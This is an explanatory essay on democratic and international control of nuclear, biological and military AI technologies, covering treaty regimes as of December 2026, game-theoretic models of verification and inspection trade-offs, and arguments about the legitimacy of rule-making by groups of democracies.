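# Democratic Control of Destructive Technologies When States Distrust One Another

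## What credible and legitimate control means

Control of destructive technologies means the rules and institutions by which states limit who may build, hold, sell or use weapons that can kill on a large scale, along with the equipment and knowledge needed to make them. Early rules dealt with conduct in war. In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to forbid the use of projectile weapons by and against Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas, bombing from balloons and bullets that expand in the body. According to Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, governments concluded after the atomic bomb appeared in 1945 that they also had to restrict the spread of some technologies in peacetime. An early attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have placed atomic energy under international control through the United Nations.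 After it failed, control developed piecemeal through separate treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, clubs of exporting countries, safety devices inside national arsenals and, for more than a decade now, talks about weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI).

Democracies, meaning states whose voters can remove the government in free elections, wrote many of these rules and own much of the technology. The question is whether they can control nuclear, biological and military AI technology in a way that other states, democratic or not, find believable and accept as rightful. A government can meet one of these demands and fail the other.

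### Four forms of control

Arms control is an agreement between possible enemies to limit weapons or military conduct. The standard definition, which Perkovich's *No Losers* adopts for a study of nuclear diplomacy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is broader. It includes "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or cheaper to prepare for. Under either definition, states can reach agreements without being on friendly terms. For example, the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, which capped each of them at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads.

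A ban open to all states imposes the same prohibition on every government that joins. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, stockpile or use biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is only a partial ban. Most of its parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five countries that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep theirs and promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

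Exporting states can also refuse to sell, and some form supplier groups, which agree on which technology to withhold and from whom. These groups exist because much of the relevant equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can, with more time or a different arrangement, enrich it for a bomb. A tank that grows cultures for vaccines can also grow anthrax. Perkovich prefers the phrase "weapons-usable technology" and points out that computer code can be used for spying, political influence campaigns or an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, and that a rocket that launches civilian satellites can also serve as a missile. No government will ban power stations or vaccines, but it can withhold the equipment or sell it on condition that somebody monitors how the buyer uses it.

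Nuclear safeguards use accounting and inspection to confirm that a state does not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each plant. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, measure samples, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the state's records.

Finally, a state can control its own arsenal. During the Cold War the United States developed the Permissive Action Link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. In Trager's account, the nearest equivalent for autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, in which the United States promised to keep them under broad command and control. As Trager notes, the directive does nothing to stop such weapons from spreading elsewhere.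 A government can adopt this kind of restraint immediately and without other states' agreement, but outsiders have little means of checking whether it is keeping to it.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because a breach would come to light and would cost more than it gained. A crude sum captures the idea. Let *G* be what a state gains by secretly breaking an agreement, *p* the chance that the others find out, and *L* what it loses if they do. The promise is worth believing when

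*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a cheating state gains 10 from a hidden weapon and loses 40 (*L*) when exposed, the other side can stop worrying once the chance of detection (*p*) passes one in four. Verification raises *p* by checking whether a state keeps an agreement, through inspections, sensors, reports or spying. Sanctions, or the prospect that the other side will rearm, raise *L*. Both approaches have drawbacks, and governments often refuse the intrusive monitoring that would make *p* large.

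States also abandon agreements openly, and even excellent verification does not solve that problem. Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. Russia deployed a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces prohibited. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and in both cases, according to Perkovich, the other party was complying. A withdrawal is certain to be detected, so *p* is 1 and only *L* can discourage it. To many foreign observers, American power seemed to have made *L* small.

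Some promises can't be verified at all. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", since five nuclear powers had said as much in 2022 and have had a formal dialogue since 2010. The declaration set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin remarked that it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration may reflect the three leaders' mood, but inspectors would have no way to catch a government breaking it.

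### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy concerns the right to make the rule. An institution has perceived legitimacy when the people affected believe it has the right to make rules for them. Researchers look for evidence of this belief in votes, speeches, surveys and decisions to leave. Normative legitimacy is an institution's actual right to rule, judged by stated moral standards, whatever people believe. The standards might require that those who live under a rule had a say in it, that it treats like cases alike, or that it protects people from a grave harm. A survey cannot settle whether an institution meets these standards, and a sound philosophical argument that a treaty is just does not establish whether Brazil or Indonesia will accept it.

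Credibility and legitimacy do not always go together, as two treaties show. The Biological Weapons Convention puts every party under the same prohibition, which is about as fair as a rule of this kind can be, but it provides no way to verify compliance. The NPT has inspectors who can check whether non-nuclear parties are keeping their promises. But it allows five states what it forbids to the rest, and India has refused to join for that reason. Whether India is right is a question of normative legitimacy. The belief of India and others that the treaty is unfair lowers its perceived legitimacy, which has consequences even if they are wrong.

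An excluded state is one that had little or no part in making a rule that binds it or denies it technology. Angola was a Portuguese colony when diplomats finished the NPT in 1968, and it is now bound by the treaty. A country whose orders a supplier group turns down is in a similar position, though it has not signed any agreement.

### Four relations of distrust

Distrust between democracies is the easiest kind to overlook. Britain, France and Germany negotiated the Iran deal alongside the United States. Although all four were democracies and allies, the United States left the deal after a change of president.

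Democracies and their rivals distrust each other, and each side's suspicion increases the other's. Perkovich writes that the United States fears Russia and China will use force against its allies, while leaders in Moscow and Beijing fear that Washington wants to change their regimes. The combined forces that the United States needs to protect all its allies look deeply threatening to Russia and China. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer and its neighbour feels less safe and arms too. President Lyndon Johnson described the problem in a secret letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. If pressure at home forced a major American build-up, Johnson wrote, the Soviet Union would surely feel compelled to respond, and both countries would have spent colossal sums without being much safer.

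Rule-makers and excluded states clashed at the NPT review conference in New York in the spring of 2026. The American delegation insisted that the final document declare that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had dropped language condemning American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded Iranian nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this account to anonymous diplomats. Many delegations also wanted the document to mention the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. One side thought Iran would not keep the rules, while the other thought the rules gave an inspected country no protection from two nuclear-armed states.

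Citizens and legislators also distrust their own governments. In 1972, while the Nixon administration was negotiating limits on missiles with Moscow and asking for more money for nuclear weapons, Senator Stuart Symington complained that the talks were serving to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Such suspicion can block an agreement, since a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. It can also help an agreement by discouraging cheating. Perkovich suggests that states without competing parties, independent organisations or free media may find cheating less risky than democracies do, because fewer people could expose it. Trager warns that an autonomous force, which needs no human soldiers, could make it easier for a government to control its own population.

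### The main regimes in December 2026

Some institutions meant to manage this distrust are in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Best' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026) that Moscow had offered to keep to the limits for the time being, but Washington had declined to talk under present conditions.

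There is no treaty on military AI yet. The main talks concern autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on arms such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and other countries blocked the opening of treaty negotiations. The parties settled for two more years of drafting and left the legal form of the result open, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

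| Regime | Date | Whom it binds | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA | IAEA 1957; NPT signed 1968, in force 1970 | Nearly all states, with different duties for five nuclear powers; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | IAEA inspectors, for civilian material in non-nuclear states; the treaty provides no inspection of the five arsenals | In force; Arms Control Association counts three review conferences in a row without an agreed outcome |
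| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972, in force 1975 | Nearly all states, equally | No inspectorate; a party may complain to the UN Security Council | In force; a working group is discussing how to strengthen it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Nearly all states, equally | Inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | In force; members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023 |
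| US–Russian treaties | From 1972; New START signed 2010, in force 2011 | The two states | Each other, by satellite, data exchange and inspection; Russia suspended its part in 2023 | New START has expired; no talks on a successor |
| Supplier groups (nuclear, chemical and biological, missile, conventional) | 1975, 1985, 1987, 1996 | Members, by political promise only; the effects fall on buyers | Each member's own export licensing office | Operating; guidelines still voluntary |
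| Military AI talks | On autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Nobody yet | Nobody | Drafting mandate for 2027–28; binding form undecided |

Perkovich notes that of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. Now that New START has ended, no nuclear-armed state has a negotiated limit on its strategic forces. The remaining inspectorates check that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them and that chemical weapons stay abolished. That is a large achievement, but their inspections do not cover the weapons that the most powerful states fear from one another.

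### Three positions

How people judge this record depends on where they think the danger lies. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that a theory of arms control must rest on a theory of what causes war, and *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, sorts arms controllers by what they think that cause is. Those who blame aggressive states want agreements that preserve the advantage of peaceful ones. Those who blame military-industrial interests want disarmament. Those who blame particular weapons, above all weapons that reward whoever strikes first, want stability. These three aims roughly match three positions on who can safely hold destructive technology.

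One position is that democracies are the safest holders of dangerous technology because voters, courts and a free press restrain them, and that they should keep it away from governments that nobody can restrain. This is the logic of advantage, which states have long acted on, though not always on democratic grounds. After the First World War, for example, the United States and Britain limited Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. *The Purposes of Arms Control* defends this logic as a coherent way to prevent war rather than just a cynical ploy. The case for democratic holders depends largely on whether elections make a state's promises more reliable. Even if they do, people subject to this arrangement may reasonably ask who gave democracies the right to hold the technology.

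The opposing view is that no state should be trusted with such an exemption, and that only universal, verified rules will do. Disarmament advocates are natural allies of this view, though one can want equal rules without wanting to abolish the weapons. The position has wide support in the autonomous weapons talks, where the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, as Jurist reports. But the states that matter most to its success have not consented. Trager doubts that they will, arguing that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and would instead authorise a few states to hold autonomous weapons and offer security guarantees to those that abstain. That arrangement looks much like the NPT and has the same problem of legitimacy.

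The last position is that mutual restraint needs only deterrence and monitoring, not trust or shared values. Each side keeps enough force to make an attack futile, gives up the weapons that would tempt it to strike first, and watches the other do the same. Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and Hedley Bull worked out the theory early in the Cold War, and Johnson's letter to Kosygin started the diplomacy that produced the missile agreements of 1972. Critics reply that weapons cannot be neatly divided into stabilising and destabilising kinds. Monitoring is also difficult with newer technology. A satellite can count missile silos, but Perkovich sees no way to verifiably limit the means of a cyberattack on an enemy's command systems. He thinks governments can at most agree to leave certain targets alone and follow norms that limit the damage.

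## Formal models of agreement between states that distrust each other

Game theorists use mathematical models to test the claim that rivals need monitoring rather than trust. The modeller specifies the players, their choices and the value of every outcome, then works out which promises each player would want to keep. The results follow logically from the assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether those assumptions fit a real pair of states.

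In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. Two states that arm against each other could in principle negotiate the settlement that their arming would produce, and save the money. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that means to comply can allow inspections, so they also ask why states refuse them.

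### The monitoring state and the arming state

In the model, state A might monitor and state B might arm. They disagree over a set of issues worth 1 in each period, and whatever share one gets, the other loses. Each period runs as follows.

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action could be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a matching build-up.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in costly conflict.
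3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to pay for an attempt to arm. The attempt may fail. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once.
4. A receives an imperfect signal. If B tried and failed, the signal reveals the attempt only some of the time. It never accuses an innocent B.

Without a deal, B tries to arm, because A will have to make better offers to an armed B. A either tolerates this or fights. B also stays closed, because openness would weaken it in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in the appendix. It has no need to hide its intention to arm, since A can work that out.

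Under a deal, B refrains from arming, and in return A gives B a larger share than B could otherwise demand. If A detects cheating, A stops the reward and both states go back to acting as they would have without a deal. The agreement needs no outside enforcer, since each side punishes the other by returning to this behaviour.

### How often A must detect cheating

Suppose first that B stays closed, so that A has only its spies and satellites. Proposition 2 in Coe and Vaynman's article gives the exact condition under which a deal can survive:

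*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The symbols mean:

- *δ*, the discount factor: how much a payoff next period is worth today, as a fraction
- *λ*, the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds
- *τ*, the chance that A detects an attempt that failed
- *k*, what an attempt costs B
- *W*, what B can expect once it is armed
- *V*, what B can expect if the deal collapses
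- *S*, the surplus from a deal: the total value of the disputed issues over time, 1/(1 − *δ*), minus what A and B would each get without one

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if an attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A notices. The right side is B's temptation, the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost. This extends the simpler condition *p* × *L* > *G* by tying the size of the penalty to what the deal saves.

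Suppose, as an illustration not based on any actual weapon, that *δ* is 0.9, *λ* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.15. Suppose also that B expects 8 once armed and 3 if the deal collapses, so B gains 5 by becoming armed. If A would tolerate B's arming rather than fight over it, the surplus is just the money B would otherwise spend on repeated attempts, which is *k*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *λ*)) = 0.15/0.19, or about 0.79.

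B's temptation is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.15 = 0.30, and the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.79 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*). The penalty outweighs the temptation once *τ* reaches about 0.36, so A must have at least about a 36% chance of detecting cheating in each period. If B kept trying at that detection rate, it would still get its weapon before A caught it about 24% of the time. B complies anyway because trying for the weapon is worth no more to it than the reward for complying.

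The threshold is sensitive to how fast a state can arm. If *λ* doubles to 0.2, the other basic inputs stay the same, and A would still rather tolerate arming than fight, the required detection rate rises to about 94%. A country that already runs a large nuclear industry therefore needs much closer watching than one that would have to start from nothing.

If A's own intelligence falls short, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors, reporting its activities or permitting overflights. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness has no military side effects, and the periods are short enough for A to react in time, some level of monitoring below certainty will always support a deal, however tempting the weapon is. For example, if A learns of any breach at once, a breach leaves A in the same military position as having no deal, and both states save the cost of arming until then, so A doesn't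 have to judge B's character or intentions.

A real inspection system has several checks, and a violator will look for the weakest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the least reliable check, because a violator needs to get around only one. An inspectorate that catches 90% of hidden chips but only 10% of falsified records would therefore have about a 10% chance of catching a violation, well below the 36% threshold.

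### When inspection reveals too much

Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also see the radar, the guard posts and the state of the equipment. Access that reassures state A about state B's compliance may therefore also give A a better chance of winning a war or an arms race, and so a reason to break the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

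A deal with inspections must therefore pass two tests. The transparency requirement has the same form as Proposition 2, with the higher detection rate that inspectors provide. (The penalties change if attacking an open B becomes A's best response.) The security requirement is new. Let *X* be the value to A of starting a conflict while B is open. The deal is safe only if

1 + *δX* − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

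The right side is the total value the two states can share, which is 10 when *δ* is 0.9. The left side adds the current period's value to what each state could take by breaking the deal. A could strike B while B is open, and B could expel the inspectors and race to arm. If those two options together are worth more than the total, no division will keep both states in the deal. With the earlier numbers, B's option is worth 3.0, and the requirement fails once *X* exceeds about 6.67.

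Suppose negotiators have two inspection plans. Under the first, inspectors can go anywhere and detect 40% of attempts, which is enough for A to rely on B's promise, but what they learn raises *X* to 7. A would then do better to attack than to comply, so B refuses. The second plan keeps inspectors out of sensitive sites. *X* stays at 6, which is safe for B, but detection falls to 25% and A can no longer rely on B's promise. Both states would gain from a deal, but given these numbers each has good reason to refuse one of the plans, so more good faith in the negotiations wouldn't help.

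The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, could happen at many military bases, and looks like conventional explosives testing, so banning it would require far more intrusive inspection to give the same confidence in compliance.

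The severity of the trade-off also depends on what else the inspected state is hiding. Where a free press reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites, an inspector learns little that outsiders don't already know. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements to come more easily between two open societies than between an open and a closed one. This is an advantage for democracies, but a closed rival can read a democracy's newspapers and still refuse inspectors at home. During the Cold War, American officials thought that openness put them at a disadvantage. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

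Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. They also suggest ways to ease the trade-off, including better sensors and a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, since one may fear that it will suppress evidence of cheating and the other that spies will penetrate it.

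### The time left to respond

Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost almost nothing compared with arming. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes the cost of monitoring and adds a deadline. It models a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The setting comes from a proposal for a verified pause by the United States and China.

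In Gan's main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival detects it in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up in the race. The expected value of cheating is therefore 3.2 minus 2.2 times the chance of timely detection, which falls to 2.5 when that chance is about 32%. As in the earlier example, detection can be far from certain and still deter cheating. But at this threshold, a country that did cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time, so a government that wants to prevent a breakout, and not only make one unattractive, would want much more monitoring.

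Detecting a breach is useful only if there is time to act on it. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the leader. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but both keep installing chips, and computing capacity doubles every six months, so a secret programme launched later would move faster. By month 24 the follower needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors must therefore find a breach sooner, which costs more, and after month 18.9 the countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

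Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of the result is more informative than the dates, which are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the baseline cost. Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable, and in the main example it extends the agreement to month 25.5. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, so the conditions for a real agreement would probably be tighter.

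*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures stability more simply, by how much an agreement raises the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. On this view, verification helps mainly by preventing a defector from building a large lead before anyone notices.

### Elections and uncertainty

In these models each state knows how tempted the other is to cheat. Real governments have to guess, and their guesses change when the other side's politics change. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that this uncertainty can make agreements more likely. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states over the same period. This broad count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

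Vaynman's argument begins with political volatility, meaning a change at home that might alter foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass unrest. Volatility makes observers who were sure of a country's intentions less sure. Vaynman defines uncertainty as greatest when a state thinks its partner is equally likely to have strong or weak reasons to cheat. The consequences of volatility depend on what the observer believed beforehand.

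States that expect each other to show restraint do not need a treaty, and monitoring would only be a burden. If they begin to doubt each other, they hedge by writing the understanding down and adding light provisions such as self-reporting. Rivals that are sure the other side will cheat have no reason to negotiate. If they become less sure, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with heavy monitoring.

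A calculation with invented numbers shows why a rival would take that risk while still expecting the other side to cheat. Suppose a government gains 6 from a deal if the other side complies. If the other side cheats, the government loses 10 without inspections or 2 with them. Inspections subtract 1 in either case. A government that puts the chance of cheating at 90% expects to lose 2.2 even with inspections, so it stays away. If a change of leader on the other side lowers that estimate to 60%, the inspected deal is worth +0.2 and the uninspected one −3.6. The government then signs, but only with inspections, even though it still thinks the other side will probably cheat.

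Scheduled elections regularly produce this kind of volatility in democracies. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman admits that precise accounts are scarce, but infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether the US government had become serious about restraint. The two countries signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in December 1987.

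If Vaynman is right, a changeable democracy is a better negotiating partner than its critics suppose, at least until an agreement is signed. Allies that once relied on an informal understanding have reason to ask for a written one, and rivals have reason to test whether a new government will make a deal. The theory explains why states make agreements and how closely they monitor them, but it doesn't explain how long the agreements last. An election can make a deal worth trying, and a later one may bring in a president who withdraws from it.

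### Which technologies can states inspect?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) propose two scales for ranking dual-use technologies.

The first scale is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. When outsiders can't tell the difference, they need more intrusive checks.

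The second scale is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A widely used technology is found near many secrets, so each inspection exposes more of them. Low cost increases integration because cheap technologies spread into more uses.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these scales to 24 weapons technologies. Some technologies changed position over time, so there are 29 episodes. The table shows where several episodes fall, along with AI, which Vaynman and Volpe discuss separately.

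| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Expected prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Best |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Modest; states rely on spying or limited inspection |
| Uranium enrichment and plutonium separation | No | Narrowly | Modest; states accept intrusive inspection |
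| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely in the economy, though few military units handle the weapons | Very poor |
| AI | Probably not | Widely in both, and increasingly so | Very poor |

Enrichment scores badly on the first scale but better on the second. Nuclear sites tend to be isolated, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they did not warn of any wider military danger. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

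Biology and AI fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where any check intrusive enough to work would reveal too much. Biotechnology has spread through medicine, farming and industry since the rise of molecular biology. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in their data that covers a dead-zone technology, and they count its lack of working verification as support for their theory. Signs that an AI system has a military purpose may lie deep in its code, and the same methods serve many weapons and commercial products. States will probably resist showing one another their algorithms.

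The forecast for AI rests on weaker evidence than the rest of the table. Vaynman and Volpe's data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not enabling technologies, so they extend the pattern to AI by analogy. Two of the five technologies in the dead zone, drones and cyber weapons, are also fairly new, and they may lack treaties partly because states have had little time to want them.

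Negotiators can also change what they limit. Long-range rockets became easier to control when the superpowers moved their missiles into silos, which look nothing like space launch pads. Under the pause in Gan's model, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, which are large physical objects, and don't need to read a rival's military code. Nuclear inspectors similarly monitor fissile material instead of bomb design. This makes detection easier, but the disclosure problem remains because a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army at once. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability when a technology is in the dead zone. States could keep the technology and would watch for the effects of forbidden acts, but they could respond only after the damage.

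### What the models take for granted

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a US president can want a deal that the Senate will reject. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, contends that partisan polarisation has made most elected officials unlikely to back any agreement that Russia, China, Iran or North Korea would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is so troublesome mainly because severe trade-offs prevent the monitoring that would satisfy hawks. Their view seems too optimistic, because better inspections would not win over people who object to an agreement's terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it hard to imagine a nuclear agreement that no significant faction in Congress would oppose as a bad bargain.

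In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can expel the inspectors and immediately recover the protection it had before they came. In practice, expelled inspectors still know where the bunkers are. A state that opens its sites to a friendly administration also gives that knowledge to later administrations, which may be less friendly. The security requirement is therefore harder to meet than the formula implies, particularly when the monitor is a democracy whose policy swings sharply.

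The models also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A knows how much state B fears inspection, whereas American officials before the 2003 war took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. The signal in their model also never falsely indicates a violation. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would leave the results mostly unchanged, but a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because compliance would no longer protect B from punishment.

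Fear of a technology gives states a reason to agree, but it can also weaken the threat of retaliation that enforces the agreement. That threat is credible only if a country that catches its rival cheating would prefer to retaliate, even if retaliation is dangerous. In Gan's main example it would, but not under the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

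In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, rejects the premise that rivals want a deal. Trachtenberg argues that China and Russia have no interest in "stability" as the United States defines it, because such stability would preserve an American-led order they want to replace. On this account, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on missile defences to hold back American technology, then carried out its largest build-up of weapons aimed at American forces. *The Purposes of Arms Control* likewise warns against treating negotiations as evidence of cooperation.

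In the models, A and B can reach a deal even though they want opposite things, because they both lose something by competing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* also finds that states have managed arms control when geopolitics were tense. Sceptics have a better argument if they claim that the surplus from a deal is small. Weisiger notes that no recent crisis has frightened leaders as the Cuban missile crisis did, so they see little harm in going without an agreement. Small changes in the surplus matter, since in the worked example cutting the cost of arming from 0.15 to 0.12 raises the required detection rate from 36% to 51%.

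A may also be unwilling to give the reward that B wants for restraint. In the model, A can always offer B a slightly larger share of whatever they are disputing. Between the United States and Russia, that might mean American concessions over Ukraine, and Weisiger expects American officials to refuse any arms deal that helps Russia win there. China might want concessions over Taiwan, which is hard to divide into shares.

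## Arguments for and against control by a group of democracies

The formal models show when two rivals would keep an agreement, but not who has the right to make rules for other states. Even if democracies always kept their promises, they would need some reason why China, Brazil or Angola should accept their decisions about centrifuges or computer chips. Philosophers and foreign-policy writers have offered several reasons. Some critics reply that a democracy cannot properly control such destructive weapons even at home.

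### A standard for rule-makers without a world electorate

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when a body such as the UN Security Council has the right to rule. On their account, a legitimate institution is justified in making rules and penalising disobedience, and the people it addresses have a reason to comply even with rules they dislike, as club members do after agreeing to the club's rules. They set a less demanding standard than justice because people disagree about what global justice requires, and progress towards it needs working institutions in the meantime.

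Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of an institution's legitimacy. The first, the consent of all states, fails because many governments violate their citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to confer. The second, world democracy, fails because there is no world public that debates common problems. The third, the consent of democratic states, is more plausible, and they keep it as a presumption that an institution is probably illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies.

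But they deny that the consent of democracies is enough. A weak democracy may join an institution because staying out would ruin it, so its consent is hardly voluntary. The chain of delegation from a voter to an international official is so long that the voter's influence almost disappears. Elected governments also answer to their own voters, not to foreigners. For example, every parliament in a supplier group could debate whether to sell a country a reactor without hearing from that country. Since democracies tend to be rich, an institution that needs only their consent may also neglect the world's poorest people.

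Their own standard has three substantive parts:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.

The more of these criteria an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Outsiders often can't tell whether it satisfies them, so Buchanan and Keohane also require the institution to publish reliable information, justify its controversial policies, and let outsiders challenge the terms on which it is accountable. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

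Nuclear rules meet this standard only in part. The NPT scores well on benefit if it has kept down the number of nuclear states. It scores badly on integrity because the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament but no longer have any negotiated limits on their arsenals. Supplier groups are weakest on openness, since they deliberate in private and give a refused buyer no way to contest the decision.

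### Preventive force, with review before and after

Suppose a government believes that a hostile neighbour will have a nuclear weapon in three years. An attack now would be preventive, meaning that it anticipates a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane argue that only an institution with fair rules could justify such an attack. Their scheme, which Banta (2020) ranks among the most sophisticated of its kind, has these steps:

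1. The state that wants to attack enters into a contract with a diverse group of other states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body judge its conduct afterwards.
3. After the attack, that body examines whether the claims on both sides were accurate and whether the action was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, sanctions fall on the attackers or on the states that opposed them.
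5. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own reviews before and after.

The scheme raises *L* in the earlier formula, the loss from exposure, for a government that invents or exaggerates a threat. If the United States had signed such a contract before invading Iraq in 2003, it would have been liable to sanctions, under terms it had already accepted, when it failed to find the weapons it had described. A government that opposed a necessary attack would also have to answer for that.

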